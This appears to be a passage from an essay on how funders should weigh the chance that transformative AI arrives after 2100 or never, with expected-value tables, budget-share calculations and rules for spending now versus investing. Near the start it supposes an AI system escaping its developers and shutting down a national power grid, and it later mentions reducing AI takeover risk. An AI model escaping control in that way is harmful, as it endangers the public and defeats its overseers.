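| Branch | Observations that should raise it | Observations that should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot be built | One ability stays out of reach for decades under every method, while machines master everything around it | Machines do something that an impossibility argument rules out |
| Too hard before 2100 | Chips stop getting cheaper, or far more computation brings little improvement | AI completes research projects lasting months, or learns new physical work as quickly as people do |
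| Capable but not transformative | AI outperforms professionals for ten years while growth stays near 2.5% | Growth rises well above its historical range, or firms reorganise much faster than they did for electricity |
| Catastrophe first | War between nuclear powers becomes more likely, or engineered pathogens become easy to make | Advanced chip production spreads to several continents, or better vaccines and detection arrive |
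| Halt | The United States and China agree on a ban that inspectors can verify | Training a dangerous system becomes cheap enough to hide, or an existing agreement collapses |

Some events belong in several rows. If an AI system escaped its developers and shut down a country's power grid, for example, that would strengthen the case for a halt and show that AI was more capable than sceptics had thought. New chip factories around the world would make it harder for either a war or governments to stop AI development.

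The forecaster will find these updates easier to make honestly if she writes down the likelihoods before she sees the result. Suppose she decides in 2026 that a complete five-year stall in AI capabilities, despite growing investment, would be five times as likely if the technology won't be ready by 2100. If the stall happens, the 10 technical points count as 50, and her residual becomes

(50 + 10) / (50 + 90) ≈ 43%

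On the panel's curve, it would take until about 2060 for waiting alone to raise a 20% residual that far.

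## Ranking causes with the residual kept in

A foundation choosing between AI safety, malaria and climate change has to compare benefits that depend on whether transformative AI arrives. If it expects such AI this century, it may plan as though arrival were certain. This is truncation, which means setting the residual to zero and scaling the remaining probabilities up to 100%. People often do it by accident, for example by copying a panel's AGI dates into a spreadsheet without noticing that they apply only if AGI arrives before 2100.

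### What truncation leaves out

The usual way to compare causes is by expected value. A funder estimates how much good a grant would do in each branch, multiplies that by the branch's probability and adds up the results:

EV = p₁ × V₁ + p₂ × V₂ + … + pₙ × Vₙ

This follows expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. Toby Ord's *Broad timelines* (2026) gives an example. Ord used to think it was too late to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have an effect and AI might transform the world first. But he puts the chance of AI doing so within that time at only one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

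Let T be the average value of a cause if transformative AI arrives by 2100, N its average value if it doesn't, and R the residual. Then

EV = (1 − R) × T + R × N

Someone who truncates keeps only T, and is wrong by

T − EV = R × (T − N)

Someone who ignores the chance that transformative AI never arrives, or arrives after 2100, will overrate causes that do more good if it arrives by 2100 and underrate causes that do more good if it doesn't. If a cause is equally valuable either way, the omission doesn't affect her estimate.

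*Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless*, by Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigation Team, quotes a 1951 prediction in which Bertrand Russell nearly left out the residual. He wrote that the century would end in human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs". None of the three happened. A funder who had planned only for those three outcomes would have seen little reason to pay for decades of diplomacy between rival nuclear powers.

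### Two causes and one budget

The invented forecaster has a residual of 20%, including 3 percentage points for a catastrophe that comes before AI. She is comparing cause A, which resembles AI safety, with cause B, whose benefits come mostly decades after a funder pays for them. The units of value are arbitrary.

| Branch | Probability | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives by 2100 | 80% | 10 | 1 |
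| Later or never, without a catastrophe | 17% | 1 | v |
| Catastrophe first | 3% | 0 | 0 |

A = 0.80 × 10 + 0.17 × 1 = 8.17

B = 0.80 × 1 + 0.17 × v = 0.8 + 0.17v

B overtakes A only if v is more than 7.37 / 0.17, or about 43. Few causes would meet that threshold, because B would have to do over four times as much good in its best branch as A does in its own, and the arrival of AI would have to eliminate about 98% of B's value. A reader of *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* suggested that transformative AI might reduce the expected value of other causes by 50% to 90%. A 90% reduction corresponds to v = 10, which gives B a score of 2.5, less than a third of A's.

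A funder who gave everything to the better cause would therefore choose A with or without the residual. But large funders usually divide their money, because the best opportunities in any one cause run out. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in a post for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that in fields with many unrelated problems, returns grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested. For example, if funding for medical research grows by 3% a year while healthy life expectancy grows by six months a decade, each extra 3% adds about 0.6 months, however large the budget is. He notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly while spending on them grew exponentially.

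If both causes follow this rule, spending x on A and y on B produces a total value of 8.17 × ln(x) + 2.5 × ln(y). The last dollar does equal good in both causes when 8.17 / x = 2.5 / y, so the best budget is in proportion to the expected values. B's share is

2.5 / (8.17 + 2.5) ≈ 23%

and after truncation it is

1 / (10 + 1) ≈ 9%

Truncation cuts B's budget by more than half but doesn't change which cause ranks first. Under the logarithmic rule, splitting $100 million in the truncated proportions does about as much good as splitting $91 million correctly.

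For a small donor, truncation can change where every dollar goes, because returns depend on the total a field receives from all donors. Suppose other donors already give $900 million to A and $100 million to B. One more dollar is worth 8.17 / 900, or about 0.009, in A and 2.5 / 100, or 0.025, in B, so the small donor should give everything to B. If she truncates, she calculates 10 / 900, or about 0.011, for A and 1 / 100, or 0.010, for B, and gives everything to A.

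The logarithmic rule is an approximation. Cotton-Barratt expects higher returns in very new fields and lower returns in very mature ones, and cites research in which the number of first-rate contributors to new fields grew with the square root of the total number of contributors. If returns to money followed a square root, the best share for each cause would be proportional to the square of its expected value. B would then get 8.6% with the residual and 1% without it.

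### How large the residual has to be

In this table, catastrophes always make up 15% of the residual, as they do for the invented forecaster.

| Residual | v at which B overtakes A | B's budget share if v = 10 | B's budget share if v = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (truncated) | None | 9% | 9% |
| 2% | 520 | 10% | 16% |
| 5% | 202 | 13% | 24% |
| 10% | 96 | 16% | 36% |
| 20% | 43 | 23% | 53% |
| 40% | 17 | 39% | 74% |

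With a 2% residual, truncation hardly matters unless B is enormously valuable in a world without transformative AI. But even forecasters who expect AI soon often have larger residuals. Ord's median date is 2038, yet his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, which leaves more than 10% for dates after 2100 or never. A reader of *Broad timelines* notes that the 90th percentile for artificial superintelligence is 2195 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 2165 for Eli Lifland. Superintelligence is a stricter milestone than transformative AI, however. A 40% residual, at the high end, is close to the mean from the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

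The value of v matters about as much as the residual. If the residual is 20%, B's share is 14% with v = 3 and 42% with v = 30. Funders probably know less about v than about the residual, because there are surveys and models of when transformative AI will arrive, but hardly anyone has measured what a legal reform achieves over a century.

### Why the branches need separate values

A single value for all 17 points of the surviving residual hides large differences between scenarios. Extinction leaves nobody for a long-horizon cause to help. If governments agree to halt AI development, they still need people who understand AI policy to maintain the agreement and prepare for its possible end. If transformative AI cannot be built, those people have much less to do, and politics, culture and older technologies will shape the coming centuries. The values below are rough guesses that reflect these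 differences.

| Branch | Points | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives by 2100 | 80 | 10 | 1 |
| Cannot be built | 3 | 0 | 20 |
| Too hard before 2100 | 7 | 1 | 10 |
| Capable but not transformative | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Catastrophe first | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Halt | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The zero values for catastrophe are a simplification, because survivors who rebuilt might still benefit from something funded today. With these values, A scores 8.40 and B scores 2.58, so B's share of the budget is still about 23%. The separate values matter once the probabilities change. If the forecaster moves ten points from arrival to one of the other branches, her residual rises to 30%.

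| Branch that gains ten points | Score of A | Score of B | B's budget share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe first | 7.40 | 2.48 | 25% |
| Halt | 8.00 | 3.08 | 28% |
| Cannot be built | 7.40 | 4.48 | 38% |

A funder who knew only that the residual had risen to 30% couldn't tell whether to give B a quarter of the budget or well over a third.

### From health to AI safety

One reader of *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* points out that insecticide-treated bed nets protect people from malaria for about three years. They do most of their good before AI or a catastrophe is likely to interfere, so their value is nearly the same in every branch. Truncation barely changes their score but raises the score of AI safety, which can change the ranking. Suppose bed nets are worth 9 in every branch. A ranks above them after truncation, with a score of 10, but below them when the residual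 is included, with a score of 8.17. Slower health work, such as building hospitals and training doctors, is more like B.

Pandemic prevention is harder to fit into the formula, because it changes the probabilities of the branches as well as their value. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI takeover. Reducing the risk of takeover is worth the drop in probability multiplied by the value of a future without one. Improving such a future is worth the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens. Similarly, a programme that lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.1% of the difference in value between a typical future without the catastrophe and one with it.

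Truncation distorts the value of pandemic prevention most. Someone who has set the probability of the catastrophe branch to zero would count only the benefits of stopping smaller pandemics. AI can also make prevention more valuable before it becomes transformative. In the discussion of their post, the Worldview Investigation Team give the example of making the ingredients of biological weapons harder to buy. This is of limited use while few people know how to make such weapons, but would help much more if AI supplied the knowledge.

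For climate policy, the date of arrival matters as well as the branch. Cutting carbon dioxide emissions today reduces warming for centuries, but AI might make clean energy much cheaper along the way. The invented forecaster gives a 40% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2050 and another 40% that it arrives between then and 2100. If a climate programme is worth 1 when AI arrives early, 5 when it arrives late and 10 in the surviving residual, its score is

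0.40 × 1 + 0.40 × 5 + 0.17 × 10 = 4.1

Almost half of this comes from AI that arrives between 2050 and 2100. An analysis that stops at 2100 keeps that part, but a funder who planned only for the next two decades would leave it out as well. Forethought compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045, and deliberately sets aside how likely each one is. Those scenarios are useful for comparing kinds of AI work, but treating them as a full list of futures would lead someone to underrate climate policy.

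Institutional reform, such as changing how countries elect leaders or appoint judges, is closest to cause B. It matters a lot if AI cannot be built, and a treaty that halts AI development would last longer between well-run governments. But a value of 1 if AI arrives may be too low, because reformed institutions could decide who controls the new systems and who benefits from them. The Worldview Investigation Team also argue that AI is less likely to solve problems that need political or cultural change, since opponents of reform will have AI too. If AI's arrival removes only half the value of institutional reform, reform is worth 5 in that branch and 10 in the surviving residual. Its share against A is then 41%, or 33% after truncation, so the residual matters less.

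AI safety is closest to cause A, and a funder can easily subtract the residual twice when evaluating it. According to a summary of *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen makes the deliberately cautious assumption that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction in the next 100 years and that $1 billion would remove one hundredth of that risk, a reduction of 1 in 100,000. The 0.1% is an overall risk that already allows for the possibility that dangerous AI never arrives, so multiplying it by 80% to account for a 20% residual would count that possibility twice. Ord's 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI is also an overall figure. With the same residual, and ignoring the slightly different end dates, the risk if AI does arrive is 0.10 / 0.80, or 12.5%, which is the figure to use when estimating the value of AI safety in the first row of the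 table.

### The case for truncating

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Otherwise a stranger could talk someone out of her savings by promising a large enough reward, even if she thought the promise was almost certainly false. Kosonen's *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* discusses views of this kind, including one she calls naive discounting, on which people should assume that outcomes with probabilities below some threshold won't happen. Truncation likewise sets the residual to zero.

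However, the thresholds philosophers have proposed are far lower than any plausible residual. The naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day, and Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768. Even a residual of 2% is 200 times Buffon's threshold. A funder could get below it only by dividing the residual into small parts. The forecaster's 3% for catastrophe, spread evenly over the 888 months from 2027 to 2100, is about 1 in 30,000 a month, and if she ignored each month separately she would ignore all 3%. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects to probability thresholds because what they exclude depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. *Against the de minimis principle* adds that a threshold either recommends ignoring risks that nobody should ignore or is unusable by people with limited information.

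A better way to decide whether the residual is small enough to drop is to calculate R × (T − N), the error that truncation causes. With a 2% residual, this error is too small to matter for most budgets when v = 10, but when v = 500 it would move about 40% of the budget from B to A.

A calculation with fewer inputs also leads to fewer mistakes and is easier for others to check. Listing many branches can even distort the probabilities. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, showed that people's estimates lean towards giving every listed possibility an equal chance. With arrival and the five branches on the list, equal chances would put the residual at 83%. Someone whose considered view is 20% would answer 36% if she drifted a quarter of the way towards that figure. If she were asked only whether AI will arrive by 2100, equal chances would put the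 residual at 50%, and the same drift would lead her to answer 27.5%.

She can fix this by estimating the total residual first and then dividing it. She can also check the total by considering several periods before 2100 and one after it, which pulls the estimate in the other direction. If five separate values seem too many, she can estimate a single value for the surviving residual, which takes little extra work and avoids most of the error in the A and B example.

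Estimates of the tail may also be unreliable, but doubt about whether the residual is 10% or 30% is no reason to set it to zero. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* lists several objections to treating small probabilities as zero, including that any threshold is arbitrary, then defends the practice on the basis of what people can know. That defence has some force for extinction risks, where survey answers depend heavily on question format. For the residual, a forecaster who thinks that 10%, 20% and 30% are equally likely gets the same expected values as one who is sure of 20%. If she prefers not to average them, she can calculate the budget at both ends of the range. With v = 10, B's share runs from 16% to 31%, well above the 9% that truncation gives.

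### Dividing the money between worldviews

Some funders don't rely on a single calculation. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* explains how the organisation divides money among worldviews, which are sets of assumptions about what matters and how change happens. The four it currently uses emphasise, respectively, measurable gains in health and wellbeing, preventing global catastrophes, scientific and technological progress, and extending moral concern to animals. Each worldview's share depends on how credible the organisation finds it overall.

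Coefficient Giving diversifies across worldviews mainly because some values may have no common scale. Someone who gives animal suffering even a little weight may rank work on factory farming far above global health, but will think that work worthless if they give it none, and no experiment could show which weight is right. The organisation also expects diminishing returns within each worldview and wants to be able to move money quickly if its views change. Karnofsky's original essay *Worldview diversification* (2016) rejects the usual reason investors diversify, which is to avoid bankruptcy, because a foundation faces nothing comparable when its grants fail and so can take risks.

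The residual differs from uncertainty about worldviews because whether transformative AI arrives by 2100 is a question of fact. People with any of the four worldviews can use the same 20%, and they still need it to divide money within a worldview, for example between AI safety and pandemic prevention. A foundation could therefore diversify between worldviews and still leave out the residual when it divides the money within each one.

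Diversifying across worldviews protects the division of money between them from truncation. If A and B belong to different worldviews and each gets half of the budget, B keeps its half whatever anyone assumes about the residual. But B would also keep its half if the residual really were 2%. Judged by the single sum, with a 20% residual and v = 10, an even split of $100 million does about as much good as $86 million split in the best proportions, compared with $91 million for the truncated split. Coefficient Giving accepts that it won't maximise impact by any single standard. This seems reasonable if A and B do kinds of good that nobody can compare, but wasteful if both save human lives.

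A funder could also treat doubt about transformative AI as a separate worldview, spending 20% of the budget on B and the rest on A. This is close to the 23% from the full calculation only because v is 10; with v = 50, the full calculation gives B 53%. Still, under the logarithmic rule, a fixed 20% does more good than the truncated 9% whenever v is above about 3, so it is a sensible fallback for a funder who can estimate the residual but not v.

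## Deciding what to fund now and what to leave for later

A funder who sets aside part of her budget for worlds where transformative AI arrives after 2100 or never arrives still has to decide when to spend it. That depends on what she would lose by waiting. She could invest the money and act once it is clearer that she lives in such a world, whereas she may have only a few years to prepare if AI arrives early.

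### The case for putting early arrival first

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares safety research aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years with research aimed at its arrival in 20 to 70 years. Only people working now can prepare for the early arrival, while many more will have a chance to prepare for the later one. Because research has diminishing returns, an extra year of it is worth more when spent on the early arrival, which fewer people will ever work on.

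He wrote the value of a little extra work on the early problem (S), relative to the later one (L), as

v(S) / v(L) = p(S) / p(L) × n(S) / n(L) × r(L) / r(S)

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how well today's researchers can target it, and r is the total work that people will have done on it by the time they need a solution. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute estimated the three ratios, and their medians give

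0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

Work on the early problem was therefore worth about three times as much, although an early arrival was less than a quarter as likely. Individual estimates varied so much that the overall ratio is about 0.1 using the lowest figure for each ratio and about 150 using the highest.

Cotton-Barratt also tried a very different assumption, that work done today attracts more work later and both fields grow exponentially. An extra researcher then enlarges the smaller field by a larger percentage, which favoured the early problem three to one. But 0.22 × 3 is 0.66, so the later problem came out about one and a half times as valuable.

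He left out the possibility that AI takes more than about 70 years, because he thought current work mattered less in that case. The forecasting panel's figures cover it. They give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2039 and at most a 20% chance of arriving after 2100, since the remaining 20% includes the chance that it never arrives, so the first ratio is at least 1. With his other medians, safety work aimed at an early arrival is worth at least 15 times as much as work aimed at the next century, or three times as much under the growth assumption. The 15 is very rough, because a handful of people guessed those medians in 2015 for a different comparison. Still, most research on making AI safe in the twenty-second century can probably wait.

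Waiting also gives funders more information. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2050, the panel's probability that it arrives after 2100 or never will have risen to a third. A funder who kept her money can then spend it on preparing for those outcomes, with better odds that one of them will happen.

Karnofsky's blog series *The Most Important Century* (2021) argues that this century's transition could shape highly stable civilisations that fill the galaxy for billions of years. If so, even slightly improving the transition would do more good than almost any other project. But AI that arrives in 2130 might shape the future just as permanently, so the argument is a reason to prioritise preparing for early AI only if people alive today can influence an early transition more than a late one. That is plausible for safety research, for Cotton-Barratt's reasons, but less so for courts and legislatures, which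 may take decades to change. Karnofsky also writes in *Call to Vigilance* that, despite the stakes, he finds it hard to end the series with the usual call to action because it is often unclear which actions would help and which would do harm.

### Whether this is an unusually influential time

A funder can give money to people working now or leave it to her successors, so she has to ask who would use it better. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) defines the influentialness of a time as the expected good that someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time. MacAskill doubted that the present is among the most influential times.

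His first argument starts from base rates. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the chance that someone picked at random is among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. Raising that chance to 1 in 10 requires evidence about 10 million times as likely if the person is in that group as if they are not. For a clinical trial that just reaches the usual threshold for significance, the equivalent ratio is around 3. The case for a uniquely important century rests on informal arguments.

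The second argument is that people's influence has grown with their knowledge. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and had never heard of most of the risks that could end civilisation. He would have done more good by passing his money to people living today. Even in 1970, nobody had worked out that a nuclear winter was possible. MacAskill expects people in 2100 to look back on current charity in much the same way.

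Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, criticised both arguments and found the definition of influentialness ambiguous. MacAskill himself conceded that rapid growth makes the present unusual. If the economy grew at even 2% a year for 10,000 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to support 10^19 times today's entire economy. Fast growth must therefore be a brief phase, and the inventions that decide the future may well come during it.

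He has since moved further. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that people who reasoned from the details of a trend had predicted the coronavirus pandemic, solar power and AI better than people who assumed that the world would carry on as usual. He now takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, though he acknowledged that superforecasters don't share many of his views. But his new position depends largely on AI arriving soon. If it arrives after 2100 or never, his older argument about growing knowledge still largely holds. A higher probability of these outcomes is therefore partly a reason to save, and a funder who wants to spend money on them now needs a further reason.

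### What cannot wait

One such reason is that some work takes decades. Ord's *Broad timelines* gives the example of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. He and MacAskill founded it in 2009, and it took 17 years to reach more than 10,000 members. About ten years ago, Ord didn't know what his colleague Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now employs hundreds of people. A funder who first wanted such a field in 2026 could not have created one that year, however much they spent. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

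MacAskill and Mia Taylor, writing for Forethought, give more examples. Politicians who win a junior office today may hold an important one in 2045, and a community of AI safety researchers in China would take many years to build. They point out that people can't always postpone such work without losing some of its benefit, even when it helps only if AI comes late. For reducing the risk of an AI takeover, they think funders have the most influence if AI research becomes fully automated around 2035, because money is hard to spend well in a hurry. Researchers who can start at once have more influence if automation comes earlier. For improving a future without a takeover, they tentatively favour focusing on automation around 2045, the latest date they consider. Their reasons, such as more time to learn and to build up resources, would apply at least as well to 2105.

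Lost expertise can also be hard to recover. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads, around the end of the Cold War. When it needed more in the 2000s, most of the people who knew the process had left, and their successors took years to work it out again. Other losses are permanent. Linguists can't record a language after its last speaker has died, and a child who dies of malaria in 2027 won't benefit from a larger health budget in 2050.

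A funder can justify malaria prevention without relying on the probability that transformative AI arrives after 2100 or never. Claims that a project's long lead time requires funding now need more scrutiny, because nearly every organisation can describe its own work as urgent. A funder can ask applicants what the same money would buy in ten years and what evidence supports their answer.

### Investing the money instead

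Patient philanthropy means investing money now so that someone can give away more later. MacAskill calculates that a fund earning a real return of 5% a year would be 17,000 times as large after 200 years. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) concluded from standard economic assumptions that patient philanthropists, who give future benefits nearly as much weight as present ones, should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

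This case can be stronger when there are other donors. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) modelled patient and impatient funders of the same public good. In the simplest versions, the impatient funders do all the spending at first, and the patient ones take over entirely later. Safety funders who expect transformative AI within ten years behave much like the impatient group. A donor who cares about scenarios where it arrives after 2100 or never could save her money for later, provided that those funders cover the near term.

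But invested funds can disappear. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* lists extinction, expropriation, changes in the values of the people in charge and the loss of good opportunities as reasons to discount the future. Even a small yearly risk has a large effect over a century or two. This table shows the expected size of a fund that starts at 1, earns 5% a year and faces a constant risk of total loss.

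| Yearly risk of losing the fund | After 74 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 17,000 |
| 1% | 18 | 2,300 |
| 3% | 3.9 | 39 |
| 5% | 0.8 | 0.6 |

We can't tell from history which row is right, because historians remember the funds that lasted and nobody has a full list of those that failed. Benjamin Franklin's bequest is one that lasted. He left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia for 200 years, and by 1990 the two funds held several million dollars.

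Share prices in 2026 reflect high hopes for AI, so shares may do badly if transformative AI never arrives, which is the outcome a fund for the residual is meant for. Forethought similarly considers shares in the leading AI companies a better investment if AI arrives soon, because a slump could come before a late arrival. A donor saving for the residual should therefore hold fewer of those shares than one saving for an early arrival.

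Bouchard (2025) objects in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* that poor people could invest the money themselves. If a donor gave them $10 billion today and they earned 7% a year, the money would grow to about $8.7 trillion in 100 years. A donor who invests on their behalf takes away their choice to spend it sooner. This is a good objection to delaying cash transfers, but a weaker one to delaying research that nobody yet knows how to do or programmes whose beneficiaries aren't born.

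### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord argues in *Broad timelines* that people should plan for the whole range of plausible dates. He recommends hedging against an early arrival, by giving it somewhat more weight than its probability alone justifies, because the world is least prepared for it. He thinks governments and universities hedge too little. He suspects that some people who already work on AI safety make the opposite mistake and bet on an early date. Cotton-Barratt worried in 2015 that his field was neglecting early arrival, partly because nobody wants to spend twenty years preparing for something that doesn't happen.

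Funders also need different plans if transformative AI arrives late. Ord notes that by 2035, different companies may lead AI, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have changed what voters want. A programme that depends on knowing the right people at today's companies would lose much of its value.

Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, agrees with Ord about the wide range but suggests acting on roughly the 30th percentile of one's timeline as a shortcut. That falls in about 2044 on the panel's overall curve, or 2041 if the residual is truncated, so the shortcut hardly depends on the residual. This makes it convenient for planning safety work but useless for deciding how much to spend on worlds without transformative AI. Two funders who agree about every year up to 2045 would follow the same plan even if one had a residual of 5% and the other 50%. Delaney accepts that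 in theory people should weigh all the dates, and that a high-school student should plan for later dates than an employee of an AI company.

### A rule for spending now

A funder should pay for residual-dependent work now if delay costs more than she gains by waiting. Let q be the probability that AI arrives before a set review date. If it does, and she has waited, she can spend her money on something worth u instead of on a programme worth only e. If it doesn't, she starts the programme late and gets V_late instead of V_now. Investment growth adds G in either case. She should fund the programme now if

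(1 − q) × (V_now − V_late) > q × (u − e) + G

The left side is the expected cost of delay. On the right are the value of the information and the gain from investing.

Suppose she applies the panel's curve to transformative AI and will review her decision at the end of 2039. Then q is 20%, and if AI hasn't arrived by then, her residual will be 25%. She has $10 million, and spending it elsewhere would produce 5 units of value at any date. If she invests the money, it earns a real 5% a year, with a 2% yearly risk of losing everything. The cost of both programmes and alternatives rises by 2% a year. By the review date, the money will on average buy about 12% more than today, so G is about 0.6.

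She is considering two programmes. The first is a network of public-health institutes that will need about 30 years to train staff and earn governments' trust. The second is a sea wall that engineers could build in ten years and that a city won't need before 2070. The values are invented, and the programmes are equally good if she funds them today.

| | Institutes, now | Institutes, 2040 | Sea wall, now | Sea wall, 2040 |
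|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives by 2039 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| AI arrives 2040–2100 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| After 2100 or never | 20 | 16 | 20 | 19 |
| Average if AI hasn't arrived by 2039 | 8 | 5.5 | 8 | 7.75 |

For the institutes, the cost of delay is

0.8 × (8 − 5.5) = 2.0

and for the sea wall it is

0.8 × (8 − 7.75) = 0.2

For either programme, waiting gains

0.2 × (5 − 1) + 0.6 = 1.4

She should therefore start the institutes now and leave the sea wall until the review. She might still buy the land for the wall today, before someone builds houses on it. Many programmes can mostly be postponed but include a small part that is urgent.

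With the residual included, funding the institutes now scores 6.6 overall, compared with 5 for spending the money elsewhere today. If she truncated, funding them now would score only 3.25, and she would turn them down. With these values, funding the institutes now beats every way of waiting only if the residual is above about 14%.

If the money's buying power grew by more than about 1.7% a year, instead of just under 1%, she should wait to fund the institutes too. Better information would also favor waiting. If she could know in 2040 whether transformative AI would arrive by 2100, waiting would be worth 7.8, because she could then fund the institutes only if they turned out to be needed. Nobody will know that in 2040, and Ord thinks the uncertainty is unlikely to be resolved until transformative AI is almost here. But a long stall in AI progress or a durable treaty would provide some of that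 information, so the rule somewhat understates the value of waiting.

Under this rule, a cause's share of the budget can differ from its share of this year's spending. Cause B's 23% in the earlier example could go partly into grants this year and partly into a fund with a review date.

### What a reviewer should check

Suppose a foundation's planning memo contains this paragraph: "Experts expect AGI by 2050. There is a 20% chance that it never comes. Adding 3% for a catastrophe and 4% for a ban gives 27%. Machines will do every job by 2098, so we should plan for the end of paid work."

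The first sentence presents a conditional median as an unconditional one. The panel's overall 50% date is about 2057. Reviewers should check what respondents had to assume when giving any date.

The 20% includes both "never" and "after 2100". In the invented forecaster's table, "never" accounts for only 6 of those 20 percentage points. A foundation that read the whole 20% as "never" might close its AI policy programme in 2060 and have nobody to advise governments when transformative AI arrived in 2115.

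The third sentence probably counts catastrophes and bans twice. The reviewer can catch both double counting and omitted branches by listing, next to each starting figure, the branches it already includes.

It is a mistake to treat a forecast of what is feasible as a forecast of what will happen. The AI Impacts survey gives a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every job by 2098, whether or not anyone uses them. It is the same mistake to read a model of the fastest feasible progress as a prediction.

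A funder can estimate the probability correctly and still plan badly. The July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* warns against treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual, and against choosing the plan that minimises regret over the one that does the most good. A foundation makes the second mistake if it splits its budget equally across decades so that nobody can blame it later.

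The memo also has no date for revising its numbers, although years without AGI should raise the 20% estimate unless other evidence lowers it. The author should record both when the respondents answered the survey and when it was published. The author should also list the date of the next review and the events that would bring it forward, such as a ban that inspectors can verify or an AI system that completes months-long research projects.
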